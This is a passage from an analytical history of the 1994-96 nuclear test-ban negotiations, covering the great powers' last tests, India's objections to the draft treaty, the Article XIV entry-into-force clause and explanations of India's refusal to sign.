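France had told the conference in 1994 that a ban must leave room for "the acquisition of simulation capabilities", which it had not yet perfected. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific, to be completed by May 1996. He said they would be the last and that France would then sign the treaty.

Shoppers responded by boycotting French wine, protesters set fire to a French mission in Australia, and television stations around the world showed French commandos boarding a Greenpeace ship near the test site. On 10 August France accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions, but it went ahead with six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. It then promised to dismantle the site.

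One purpose of the French tests was to provide data for a simulation programme similar to the American one but smaller. The French programme combined large computers with an X-ray machine for photographing non-nuclear implosions and a giant laser, the Mégajoule, which France planned to build near Bordeaux. Switzerland told the conference that experts disagreed about whether France needed more tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Still, France had already conducted some 200 tests and was willing to face a worldwide boycott to conduct six more. This supports India's view that simulation was open mainly to states that had already conducted many tests.

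Britain had less choice because it tested in Nevada. When Bush signed the moratorium, a British device was already in its shaft there, and at least two more tests were planned. Britain had to finish the warhead for its Trident missiles without these tests. It kept asking for occasional safety tests until April 1995. That September, after the American and French announcements, it accepted a ban on any release of nuclear energy from a weapon test, "no matter how small".

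Russian officials were furious about the zero-yield decision. Yeltsin appeared to endorse it at a summit in October 1995, but Russia did not formally accept it until 14 May 1996. It then announced conditions very similar to Clinton's, including its own stewardship programme and a right to resume testing if it lost confidence in a key weapon.

American officials had meanwhile drafted a plan to help Russian weapons scientists keep up their skills under a test ban. The October 1995 drafts, held in the Clinton Presidential Library, propose joint work on lasers, the ageing of materials and computer models to predict that ageing. The work would start only after the treaty was signed, and would exclude secret information and anything directly applicable to weapon design.

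### Why China accepted the ban

Of the five states, China is the best test of India's argument. It had conducted as few tests as Britain and had no ally's laboratories to rely on, and its own experts thought the ban unfair. Sun, who worked in the Chinese weapons complex, compared the five programmes in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) and concluded that a ban would constrain China's the most. Kulacki recalls a 2002 talk in Beijing by a scientist who had played a key role in the Chinese tests and believed that the United States and Russia had wanted a ban to "lock in" their lead.

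According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, China's weapons scientists and much of its military told the government that the country was "not technically ready" to sign the treaty. They feared that the United States would maintain its weapons through stewardship and build missile defences, which would make it harder for China's small force to retaliate.

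China therefore tested while it could, carrying out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Gill and Medeiros suspect that its demands in Geneva, such as the right to civil nuclear explosions, were partly a way to gain time. On 6 June 1996 Ambassador Sha Zukang announced a "political decision to participate in earnest" in the talks, a phrase Canada later quoted to the Conference on Disarmament (1996). That month the Chinese government said it would carry out one more test before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons". The test took place on 29 July, and a moratorium began the next day. China signed the treaty on 24 September, directly after the United States. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) recounts how American reports since 2019 have alleged that China and Russia have probably tested in secret.

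Some explanations for China's choice are technical. Kulacki writes that the last tests helped to perfect a warhead small and light enough for a truck-mounted missile, which became the mainstay of the Chinese force. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, likewise assumed that China was close to a breakthrough when it signed. In 1999 a US congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. Beijing replied that it had learned to make small warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. On either account China had good reason to trust its designs by 1996, though Beijing's version is hard to reconcile with its scientists' plea that they were not ready.

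Outside pressure is another possible explanation for China's moratorium. After January 1996 China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had protested about the test site near their borders. A Chinese negotiator told China Daily (2014) that the United States had also pressed China hard. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) described the moratorium as partly a response to the appeals of states without nuclear weapons. But China had resisted those appeals for more than two years, and Japan never cut off its loans, which were worth far more than the grants.

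China's Foreign Ministry argued that signing would improve the country's standing as a great power, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and help keep the peace that economic growth required. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report sympathetic to Beijing, adds that China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and already had an effective force for self-defence. The leadership sided with the ministry and rejected the military's request to keep testing.

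The new warhead probably best explains the timing, while the ministry's case helps explain why the scientists did not get even more tests. China's conduct supports the technical side of India's argument, because China was behind and valued test explosions enough to double their rate despite worldwide protest. It also shows that a government can prefer to join a ban it considers unequal.

India had less to gain from the same choice. China already had hydrogen bombs, recognition as one of the five nuclear-weapon states and time for a last series of tests, while India had tested only once, in 1974. China also insisted in Geneva that the treaty should not take effect until every country able to test, including India, had joined. A ban on those terms would have left China behind the United States but kept India far behind China.

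## June 1995 to August 1996: India's case against the draft treaty and the American reply

### The wording India proposed in June 1995

For the first year and a half of the talks, the five nuclear-weapon states argued mostly among themselves about which experiments the ban would cover. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who then chaired the working group on legal questions, brought the subject back to the other delegations on 27 June 1995. The timing was awkward for the five because China had tested six weeks earlier, France had just announced a new series of tests, and it had become public that the Pentagon wanted explosions of several hundred tons.

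In March, Australia had proposed a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording that eventually became Article I. Indonesia now wanted to delete the first "explosion", so that the treaty would ban every nuclear weapon test, explosive or not. India kept the word but added a ban on "any release of nuclear energy" caused by squeezing fissile or fusion material together "by chemical explosive or other means". Ghose, India's new ambassador, adapted the idea from the Natural Resources Defense Council. Johnson writes that Ghose first consulted the Group of 21, the conference's non-aligned members, and that some but not all of them supported her.

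The three texts drew the line in different places.

| Activity | Australian text (adopted) | Indonesian text | Indian text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear experiment | banned, as governments read it from August 1995 | banned | banned |
| Subcritical experiment | legal | banned | probably banned |
| Laser fusion | legal | banned if it counts as a weapon test | banned |
| Computer calculation | legal | meant to be banned | legal |

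The Indian column follows from the words "release of nuclear energy". A subcritical experiment may release a minute amount, so a strict reader would call it illegal. A computer simulation releases none, so India's treaty language never covered the simulations that its diplomats complained about. The Indian press was sometimes imprecise about India's proposed wording. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, for example, attributes to India the proposal to delete the word "explosion", which was Indonesia's idea.

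Australian, British and German diplomats ridiculed the Indian draft in public. The draft obliged each state to prevent explosions even in places beyond its control, which no government could do, and it banned laser fusion, which India wanted to develop. The Indian delegation offered to revise the text and asked the critics to help, but according to Johnson, neither the Western delegations nor the campaign groups replied.

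In 1996 India inserted the word "rapid" before "assembly or compression" to avoid banning laser fusion. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the disarmament group that Johnson ran, records that other delegations remained unconvinced. Their doubts were reasonable, since a laser compresses its pellet faster than any chemical explosive can. The nuclear-weapon states also objected that India's text would outlaw the use of nuclear weapons in war. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) remarks that one could read the Australian text the same way.

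### January 1996: the loophole objection

The zero-yield decisions of August 1995 gave India part of what it had asked for by ruling out hydronuclear experiments. But the Americans were planning subcritical experiments in Nevada, and the argument shifted to work that involved no nuclear explosion.

John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, tried to reassure the conference on 23 January 1996. He listed weapons that no state could "pursue confidently" without tests, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, weapons designed to emit microwaves or electromagnetic pulses, and "mini-nukes".

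Two days later, Ghose said she wanted a treaty with "no loophole for activity, either explosive based or non-explosive based" aimed at refining nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Several times that year she compared the draft with the 1963 treaty, which had moved testing underground. The Acronym Institute quotes her as saying that India did not want the new treaty "to drive testing into the laboratories by those who have the resources".

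This loophole objection has four premises:

1. The treaty should stop existing arsenals from improving, as well as stopping new ones from appearing.
2. The draft bans only explosions.
3. States with long test experience can improve their weapons without explosions.
4. States without that experience cannot.

If all four hold, the treaty stops the followers while the leaders carry on, and the remedy is to ban more.

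The second premise is clearly true. To support the first, India could cite the conference's January 1994 mandate, which called for a treaty against proliferation "in all its aspects", including vertical proliferation. But the mandate asked only that the treaty "contribute effectively" to that goal, which a treaty could do by slowing the improvement of weapons without ending it.

Ghose's remark about resources understated her case for the fourth premise. A state could buy computers and lasers, but not the secret results of other states' tests. She came closer to this point in June, when she complained that states were still testing to gather data for simulation. Holum would dispute the third premise.

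Ghose also tried to get the principle into the preamble. In January she proposed a sentence stating that the treaty's "principal objective" was to end the qualitative improvement and development of nuclear weapons. Non-aligned states widely supported this, as did some in the West. France, Britain and the United States refused to call it an aim of the treaty but were willing to mention it as an effect. The final preamble therefore describes an end to nuclear explosions as "constraining" the improvement of nuclear weapons and "ending" the development of advanced new types.

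If the parties had agreed that the treaty's purpose was to end the improvement of nuclear weapons, a critic could have accused a laboratory that improved a warhead by simulation of defeating that purpose. The adopted wording treats limits on improvement as a result of the treaty rather than its aim, so the critic could only say that the treaty had constrained improvement less than its negotiators hoped.

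### 15 February 1996: the freeze objection

In her next major speech, Ghose made a different argument, which the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1996) gives in full. Even a truly comprehensive treaty, she said, would "freeze the nuclear status of all countries", leaving some able to threaten the existence of others "for eternity". She argued that the others could feel secure only if the freeze were short and led to the elimination of nuclear weapons. She called an open-ended promise to disarm "an unsigned promissory note".

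The premises of this freeze objection are that

1. a complete ban would hold every state at its present nuclear status;
2. that status is unequal, and the inequality endangers the states without nuclear weapons;
3. they can reasonably accept the danger for a limited time, but not permanently; and
4. a promise to disarm without a date does not limit the time.

Its remedy is a deadline. A wider ban would not help, because Ghose had already assumed the widest ban possible.

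People often merge the two objections, though they start from opposite assumptions. The loophole objection assumes that the treaty would leave the leaders free to advance, and the freeze objection assumes that it would stop everyone. Ghose did not contradict herself by raising both, since she introduced the freeze with an "if". The freeze objection is the more fundamental. Closing every laboratory would have met the loophole objection but made the freeze more complete. If the five had instead agreed to abolish their weapons by a certain year, their laboratories' work in the meantime would have mattered much less.

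Ghose also answered those who thought deadlines unrealistic. She said the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the two treaties on strategic arms all set dates for meeting their targets. This shows that governments can disarm to a timetable, but the two governments had negotiated the cuts in those treaties before they fixed the dates. India wanted a commitment to a timetable before anyone had worked out the cuts. Ghose did not name a year. She wanted a committee of the conference to negotiate a series of treaties, each within a set time, perhaps starting with one against the use of nuclear weapons. India would leave the bargaining over numbers to the nuclear powers, "since we have nothing to trade".

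The historical record supported the fourth premise. The nuclear-weapon states had promised in 1968 to pursue disarmament, and 28 years later they still had large arsenals. A promise with a deadline would have been no easier to enforce, but everyone would have known when the five states had broken it, and India would then have had a clear reason to leave the treaty.

India had other ways to obtain such a reason. The treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that events have endangered its supreme interests, and France stated for the record that the safety and reliability of its weapons were such an interest. India could have signed with a similar statement about disarmament. It could also have supported the early American proposal for an easy exit after ten years, which would have let any member end its own freeze at that point. In 1994, however, India had insisted on a permanent ban.

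India secured one change, a requirement that the review conference due ten years after the treaty takes effect also consider whether the parties are realising the purposes in the preamble. None of its other January 1996 proposals for the preamble survived.

### 20 June 1996: the refusal

Ramaker, who now chaired the whole negotiation, put forward a complete draft on 28 May. Ghose rejected it three weeks later in a speech that combined both objections with a third argument, about India's security. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996) contains the speech.

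She first said that the draft's prohibitions were so narrow that they amounted to a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty". States had been testing even during the talks, partly to collect data that would let them use computers to "preserve and refine capabilities into the distant future". She thought the draft owed more to "the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than to disarmament.

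She was "equally, if not more, concerned" that some delegations had blocked any serious commitment to disarm. Governments had banned chemical and biological weapons outright, and the only reason she saw for treating nuclear weapons differently was the wish to keep a monopoly. She cited new plans to use nuclear weapons against chemical or biological attacks, and the arguments that some nuclear-weapon states had made in their defence before the International Court of Justice.

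Then she turned to India's neighbours, who she said were continuing their weapon programmes "either openly or in a clandestine manner". She evidently meant China and Pakistan. She said India had demonstrated its capability and was choosing restraint, but "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while others refused to give up their weapons. India would not sign the treaty in its present form or accept a clause that required its ratification for the treaty to take effect.

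The security argument does not depend on the loophole, because even if the laboratories had closed, China would still have had its hydrogen bombs and India only one test. The argument is closer to the freeze objection, but more specific, because it concerns the countries on India's borders. A state with no plans to build nuclear weapons could have made either of the other two arguments, but only a state that wanted to keep the option of building them would object to restraints on its "capability".

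India's ambassador in New York, Prakash Shah, told reporters on 30 August that India was still willing to negotiate a test ban linked to the elimination of nuclear weapons "in a time-bound framework" (United Nations, 1996).

### 1 August 1996: Holum's reply

By the time Holum returned to Geneva, the United States had decided to accept Ramaker's revised draft without changes. Holum's speech, recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), addressed the main criticisms one by one without naming India.

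Some delegations wanted the treaty to cover non-explosive experiments, "or even mathematical calculations". Holum mentioned "the impossibility of verifying such constraints" but did not explain it. He mainly argued that stewardship would not allow the United States to build new types of nuclear weapons or find a technical substitute for testing, so the treaty would end vertical as well as horizontal proliferation.

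He said that the duty to pursue disarmament came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members had reaffirmed in 1995, and that five paragraphs of the draft treaty's preamble referred to it. Adding goals that nobody could yet achieve was "a formula not for progress, but for paralysis". He argued that if earlier governments had refused every step until they could agree on the last one, tests in the atmosphere would still be legal, and the United States and the former Soviet Union would not be dismantling two thirds of their strategic warheads.

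He also denied that the Americans had written the treaty. They had wanted the ten-year exit, an exemption for hydronuclear experiments, and inspections that would go ahead unless two thirds of the treaty's council voted against them, and had got none of them. The choice, he said, was now "between this treaty and no treaty at all".

Ghose had already answered one of these points in February. The test-ban talks had begun before the 1995 conference, on a mandate from the whole General Assembly, and she did not want disarmament treated as part of a bargain that India had never joined. Holum's reply did not help her much, because the five nuclear-weapon states owe their disarmament obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the other members, and India was not one.

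His argument about small steps is better. The partial test ban of 1963, which India supported, did much for public health even though it hardly slowed the arms race. But the same history also supports India's case, because governments then waited 33 years before taking the next step.

### Whether anyone could have checked a ban on calculation

Holum was almost certainly right about calculation itself. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, reminded the same meeting that nuclear explosions "are not silent activities". The treaty's monitoring stations record the shock waves from explosions in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect the radioactive material released. A computer calculation leaves no such traces, and the same machine might run a weather model the next day. To detect an illegal calculation, inspectors would have to enter the weapons laboratories and read secret programs and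 test data, which would teach them a good deal about bomb design.

Satellites can photograph physical signs of stewardship, such as a giant laser under construction or activity at a test site. A rule closing the test sites, as France had promised to close its own in the Pacific, would have been much easier to check than a rule about what scientists may calculate. It would have slowed the leading nuclear powers somewhat, though they could have moved small subcritical experiments elsewhere.

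Holum's principle that a treaty must be enforceable also counted against his own government's position, since the United States had agreed to ban hydronuclear experiments, which outsiders would probably not detect. A state that broke this ban would still run some risk of discovery, because it would need fissile material, explosives and a place to set them off, while a state that broke a ban on calculations would run almost none.

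An unverifiable ban can still have some effect, since many governments obey the law even when nobody can check. But it can also damage relations between the members. Ghose cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, though it has no system of inspection. On the day of her February speech, Germany's disarmament commissioner, Rüdiger Hartmann, called this lack of inspection "a serious flaw", because it had led to suspicions that nobody could resolve.

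Some states that wanted a broader ban also wanted to limit inspections. Pakistan said that inspections should be "a rare and exceptional occurrence", and Iran opposed using other countries' intelligence to trigger them. A ban on simulation would have required more intrusive inspections than any government, nuclear-armed or not, was offering to accept.

### Old designs and new ones

Holum and Ghose could both be right, because Holum spoke of "new types" and "new generations" of weapons, while Ghose spoke of refining them. The weapons on Holum's January list depend on physics that few designers had ever tested, so a ban on explosions would seriously hinder their development. But a laboratory can take a warhead it has already tested and give it a better fuse, a new casing or a different choice of yields. A rival might consider the result a new weapon even if the laboratory calls it maintenance.

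The nuclear-weapon states had run into this problem themselves. When Britain and France asked for the right to conduct occasional safety tests, the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Johnson suggests that these three shared a worry of the non-nuclear states, that nobody could verify whether a safety test was really helping to modernise a weapon. If outsiders cannot tell maintenance from development when a state sets off a nuclear explosion, they are unlikely to do better when the work is done on a computer. Scientists use the same programs and experiments for both, and the difference is mainly in what they intend to build.

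Holum was therefore asking other governments to trust a statement about American intentions. The statement was probably sincere, but it did not bind his successors, and Clinton's safeguards committed the laboratories to continued progress in nuclear technology. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, gave a more balanced account at the same meeting, saying that the treaty "could allow some qualitative development of nuclear weapons" but would still do a lot to restrain new types. His account roughly matches the treaty's preamble.

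### Whether a freeze hurts a follower more than a race

Ghose compared the freeze with a world that was disarming, while Holum compared it with having no treaty, which would let anyone go on testing. India had to weigh both comparisons, because refusing the treaty would not bring disarmament any closer.

Without a ban, the leaders could test too, so a follower might fall even further behind. But a country usually gains more from its early tests than from later ones. The JASON scientists had found that the United States, after more than 1,000 tests, had little need for another. In July 1996 the Congressional Research Service's *Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests* concluded that testing would appear to offer India "large technical benefits".

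Suppose, as a rough approximation, that designers learn the same amount each time they double their total number of tests. India, which had tested once, could double its total three times with seven more explosions. The United States, which had tested 1,030 times, would need 7,210 more. The real relationship is surely less tidy, but under any similar assumption a ban deprives the follower of more knowledge than it does the leader. This would be true even if nobody could simulate anything, so the freeze objection does not depend on the loophole.

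But India was also ahead of Pakistan, which had never tested. By the same reasoning, Pakistan's first few explosions would teach it even more than India's next few would teach India. A race would help India catch up with China but also help Pakistan catch up with India, while a freeze would preserve both gaps.

How much a follower loses in a freeze also depends on whether it would otherwise have tested. Signing takes a great deal from a state that plans to test, but a state with no such plans loses nothing and gains whatever restraint the treaty puts on the leaders. India described its restraint as a matter of policy, so in principle it could have been in either position.

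### Why other non-aligned states signed

Most of the non-aligned states had already given up nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the freeze didn't take away anything they still had. Many agreed with India's objections to the draft. The table summarises what six of them told the conference in 1996.

| State | Complaint or demand | What it was prepared to accept | Signed by March 1997 |
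|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Wanted a ban on all tests, explosive or not | The Australian text, from February | yes |
| Iran | Simulation and subcritical tests stay legal | The narrow scope, if the preamble promised dated disarmament and an end to improvement | yes |
| Colombia | Computer simulation stays legal, which may preserve an unacceptable status quo | A treaty that contributes to eliminating nuclear weapons | yes |
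| Sri Lanka | The treaty will only "ban the bang" | A limited treaty now, with work on a fuller one later | yes |
| Brazil | No real commitment to disarm | The draft as it stood | yes |
| Pakistan | Some improvement stays legal | A flawed treaty, if India joins too | no |

Iran's signature is the most striking, because on 20 June its ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, had described the two promises in the preamble as a minimum. The final text contained neither, yet Iran signed within a week of the treaty opening for signature. Egypt had also been unhappy about the American subcritical programme, and for a while it took up the wording that Indonesia had dropped, with support from Iran, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. They gave up when Ramaker kept the Australian text in two successive drafts.

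Brazil's delegate, Saboia, argued for accepting the draft because, despite its "many deficiencies", it offered the best chance of outlawing test explosions that year. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, saw the test ban as part of the programme for carrying out the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could not easily take that view, because it rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

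Thirteen non-aligned states, including Pakistan, Iran, Mexico and Brazil, jointly proposed a preamble that called for an end to the improvement of nuclear weapons and for talks on eliminating them within agreed time-frames. India would not join them and insisted on negotiating directly with the five nuclear powers on the basis of its own wording. The Acronym Institute believes this weakened the whole non-aligned group. The Western nuclear powers refused to strengthen the preamble unless India first promised to sign.

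In August, 28 of the conference's 30 non-aligned members put forward a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons, to be discussed in later talks, so that they could pursue disarmament without holding up the test ban. By March 1997, 142 states had signed the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute.

Pakistan had joined in the criticism but still called the treaty "good for the world and good for our region". Its ambassador told the conference, however, that if one of the eight states able to test kept the right to do so, the other seven would too. Neither India nor Pakistan signed the treaty.

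## June to September 1996: the entry-into-force clause, the veto and the dispute over India's motives

### A clause that named 44 states

The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished in 1992, needed ratification by any 65 states to become binding. Ramaker's draft test ban of 28 May 1996 followed a British suggestion and instead required ratification by 37 named states, each of which was to host a main earthquake-monitoring station or a laboratory for analysing radioactive particles. They included India and the other seven states able to test.

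On 26 June, six days after Ghose announced India's refusal, India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network. According to Mistry, this would have taken India off the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. But on 28 June, Ramaker issued a new draft with a different list, made up of 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear reactors. India could hardly get off this list, because it would have had to give up its reactors. Under this clause, Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified.

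Britain, Russia and China insisted on the clause, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Britain argued that a ban that left out any country able to test would miss the chance to make a real contribution to non-proliferation. China called the accession of all such countries the "legal guarantee" of the treaty's aims, and Pakistan said nobody could expect it to accept a one-sided restraint. Russia did not explain its position in Geneva. Some observers suspected that Britain and Russia were unenthusiastic about the ban and did not mind if it never took effect. Others thought China was the most insistent and Britain took the blame.

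The United States, Japan, Canada, most of the European Union and most non-aligned members preferred a looser rule. They thought India would be easier to persuade once the anger in its press had died down. Sceptics pointed out that years of pressure had not brought India, Pakistan or Israel into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States eventually accepted the clause because it feared that reopening one article would lead to reopening the rest.

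Gujral, India's foreign minister, complained to parliament that the new formula was "suddenly introduced" after India had left the talks (Gujral (1996), in *Statement Re*). He overstated the surprise, since entry into force had also depended on India under the May draft, and in 1994 India had wanted "key" countries included from the start. But the new list did remove the way out that India had just used.

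India's main charge was coercion. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose called it unprecedented to deny a sovereign country "its right of voluntary consent". The United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996) reports that Prakash Shah, India's ambassador in New York, spoke of "implied coercion" and said the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

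The clause did not legally oblige India to do anything, because a treaty does not bind a state that stays out of it. But the treaty could not enter into force for anyone without India, which gave other states a strong reason to press India to join. Article XIV also lets the states that have ratified hold a conference if the treaty is not in force after three years, and agree on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Indian officials feared that these measures could include sanctions.

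Ramaker stated formally that the clause did not refer to coercive action by the UN Security Council. On 8 August the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, wrote to Gujral that the United States did not read it as allowing sanctions against India, and offered to confirm this in an exchange of notes. Gujral replied that one government's assurance could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty. He also pointed out that the negotiators had just changed their supposedly final draft for China, which wanted on-site inspections to be harder to approve. India proposed that any 65 ratifications should bring the treaty into force, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. This would have let the ban take effect without India, but the clause's supporters refused.

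### The veto in Geneva and the vote in New York

The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. On 16 August its test-ban committee reported that it could not agree on the treaty or on sending it forward. Iran had joined India in opposing the text at that stage, according to Mistry. On 20 August Ghose told the full conference that India would not let it send the text to the General Assembly "in any form". The conference adopted the committee's report without a treaty attached. Two days later India also stopped the conference from sending that report to the Assembly session that ended in mid-September.

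Australia bypassed the veto the same day by submitting the text to the Assembly as its own proposal. The Assembly decides by vote, so India could not block the text there. Shah argued that the Assembly had agreed in December 1995 only to endorse a treaty that came from the conference, and that no such treaty existed. Russia and China also disliked the procedure and declined to sponsor the resolution, but 127 other states sponsored it.

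On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Another 19 members did not vote, some because they had fallen behind on their UN dues and lost the right to vote. India declared that it would never sign "this unequal Treaty", "not now, not later". The treaty opened for signature two weeks after the vote.

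After the vote, Shah said India had not lobbied and was prepared to stand alone. He added that almost every non-aligned speaker had shared its objections to non-explosive testing and to the lack of a disarmament timetable, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). The record of the UN General Assembly's *124th plenary meeting* (1996), held on the morning of the vote, largely supports him. Egypt's delegate called the text "yet another partial nuclear-test-ban treaty". Zimbabwe's said the treaty would keep threshold states out of the nuclear club without dissolving it, making the club "even more exclusive". Bangladesh's said it would be "a clear breach of faith" for nuclear-armed states to go on refining their weapons by simulation.

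Yet Egypt and Zimbabwe announced that they would support the treaty, and Iran said it would go along with it. These governments viewed the text much as India did, so the objection alone cannot explain why India refused.

### Keeping the option to test

On the day of the Geneva veto, the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere". The broadcaster RFE/RL (1996) reported his view that India opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, meaning its freedom to build nuclear weapons later. Indian ministers said openly that they wanted to keep that freedom. Gujral told the Parliament of India on 2 August, "We cannot allow this option to be restricted in any manner."

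India's weapon designers had technical reasons to want more tests. *Nuclear Testing in South Asia and the CTBT* (Koch, 1996) explains that the yield and reliability of the 1974 device were in doubt, and that India needed a smaller warhead to fit on a missile. American intelligence experts suspected that India was also working on a boosted or hydrogen weapon. A. N. Prasad, the director of India's main nuclear research centre, called tests "vital to validate theoretical models".

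In December 1995 American newspapers reported that satellites had detected activity at Pokharan, the desert site of the 1974 explosion. Workers appeared to be clearing a test shaft and possibly preparing to install instruments. The Indian government denied the reports and then called them "totally speculative", and a spokesman suggested the activity was probably a routine military exercise. American officials warned that a test would trigger sanctions under a 1994 law, cutting off aid, loans, credits and export licences. On 19 January Holum said Indian officials had privately calmed American fears. India did not test, but months later the equipment was still at the site.

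American intelligence officials could not tell whether the preparations had a technical or a political purpose. If the purpose was technical, a test might still have been years away. Koch suggests that Prime Minister Rao may have wanted to gain popularity by seeming ready to test, without facing the consequences of a test. Mistry adds that the activity may have been a warning to foreign governments not to press India too hard. Either way, India appears from the reports to have been keeping open the option of a test while its diplomats were asking for a wider ban.

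This explanation does not easily explain India's position in 1994, when it supported a ban that would have closed its option and did not make disarmament a condition. It must also explain why India did not test in 1996. A government that simply wanted the data could have tested first and signed afterwards, as China did and as Koch thought India might. But a government that had not decided whether it would ever need to test had good reason to stay out and wait, which fits India's conduct in 1996 fairly well. India did test in May 1998, but under a different government.

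Shah insisted that India's opposition was unrelated to any change in its policy of not testing. When a reporter asked what practical reasons a nuclear power like India had for refusing, he avoided the question by replying, correctly, that treaties recognised only five nuclear-weapon states.

### China and Pakistan

In Ghose's June speech, India gave its neighbours' weapon programmes as a reason for refusing the treaty. The Indian scholars Patil and Kumar also link India's change of position to its view that its security was worsening, and to its wish to avoid a discriminatory regime. Koch thought Indian policymakers worried mainly about China and less about Pakistan. A test ban could have left India permanently inferior to China, without a credible deterrent.

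Members of parliament spoke in these terms on 2 August. George Fernandes said that China had 300 warheads and was helping Pakistan develop its own warheads. S. Bangarappa mentioned Chinese M-11 missiles in Pakistan. Several speakers noted that China had conducted a nuclear test on 29 July.

But these fears were not new, and India had supported a test ban despite them. As late as March 1996, its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that India did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. Mistry thinks the danger from China had diminished by then, because relations had improved and India had stronger conventional forces. He also points out that India joined the partial test ban in 1963, only a year after China defeated it in war, though China did not yet have the bomb.

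The threat from China was not new, but it may have mattered more to India as the deadline approached. In 1994 the treaty was a distant prospect, and India could support it without deciding how much it might need a better weapon against China, but by June 1996 it had to decide. Even then, there were security arguments for the treaty as well as against it. K. Sundarji, a former head of the Indian army, wrote that even a flawed ban would serve India because it would hold back the nuclear programmes of China, Pakistan and others.

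### The election, the press and parliament

Mistry stresses domestic politics more than any other explanation. Rao's Congress party lost power in the elections of April and May 1996. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had promised to "exercise the nuclear option", governed for less than two weeks. A minority coalition called the United Front took over on 1 June and refused the treaty less than three weeks later. India's speeches in Geneva only then began to present the treaty as a threat to national security, an argument with far more appeal to voters than disarmament.

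Mistry argues that the Congress government of 1994 could have signed a test ban because it had a majority and faced no election that year. By 1996 signing would have been very unpopular. Koch reports a December 1995 India Today poll in which 62 percent of respondents approved of testing to develop nuclear weapons. Of these, 54 percent still supported testing if it brought economic sanctions.

Newspapers published some arguments for signing, mostly on their opinion pages, but their headlines were more hostile. The Hindu ran "CTBT: Can India Resist the Blackmail?" on 23 July, and the Times of India ran "Moment of Truth for Independent India" on 12 August. Most of the anger targeted the United States, though Britain, Russia and China had pushed hardest for Article XIV. Mistry found no article on either side that mentioned India's support for the treaty in 1993 and 1994.

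The 2 August debate in India's Parliament was just as one-sided. "The whole nation is of one view on this issue," the Speaker said while trying to keep to the timetable. Rasa Singh Rawat of the BJP wanted India to build an atomic bomb, and quoted a Sanskrit verse in which the gods turn down a lion and an elephant as sacrifices but accept a goat. Ramesh Chennithala of Congress said that the treaty would not close any weapons laboratories or put any scientists out of work.

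The few complaints were about how the government had handled the matter. Jayanta Rongpi objected that the government had not asked parliament for a mandate before the talks and that members now had two or three minutes each to speak. Suresh Prabhu asked why defence spending was not rising if India was serious about keeping its nuclear option. Gujral thanked the house for its unity and said that successive governments had all followed "the same policy" during the talks. That description left out how much India's demands had changed since 1994.

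The timing only partly fits an explanation based on domestic politics, because India proposed its wider ban in June 1995, when Congress still had a majority and the election was ten months away. The United Front also made concessions on other weapons. It suspended the Agni missile programme in December 1996, despite criticism, and declared India's chemical weapons in June 1997 with little outcry. A weak government could evidently compromise on defence, so its weakness does not explain why nuclear weapons were different. Mistry argues that they were different because Indians saw the nuclear programme as a symbol of independence and great-power status. Domestic politics therefore explains why the government could not back down in 1996 better than it explains why India first raised its demands.

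### Discrimination and the charge of hypocrisy

India said it objected on principle to a treaty that preserved the privileges of five states. This fits the events of 1995 well. In March 1995 an Indian newspaper predicted that the United States might settle for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 25 years. According to Mistry, the treaty's indefinite extension in May shocked India's officials and security analysts, who transferred their old opposition from that treaty to the test ban. India proposed its wider ban the following month.

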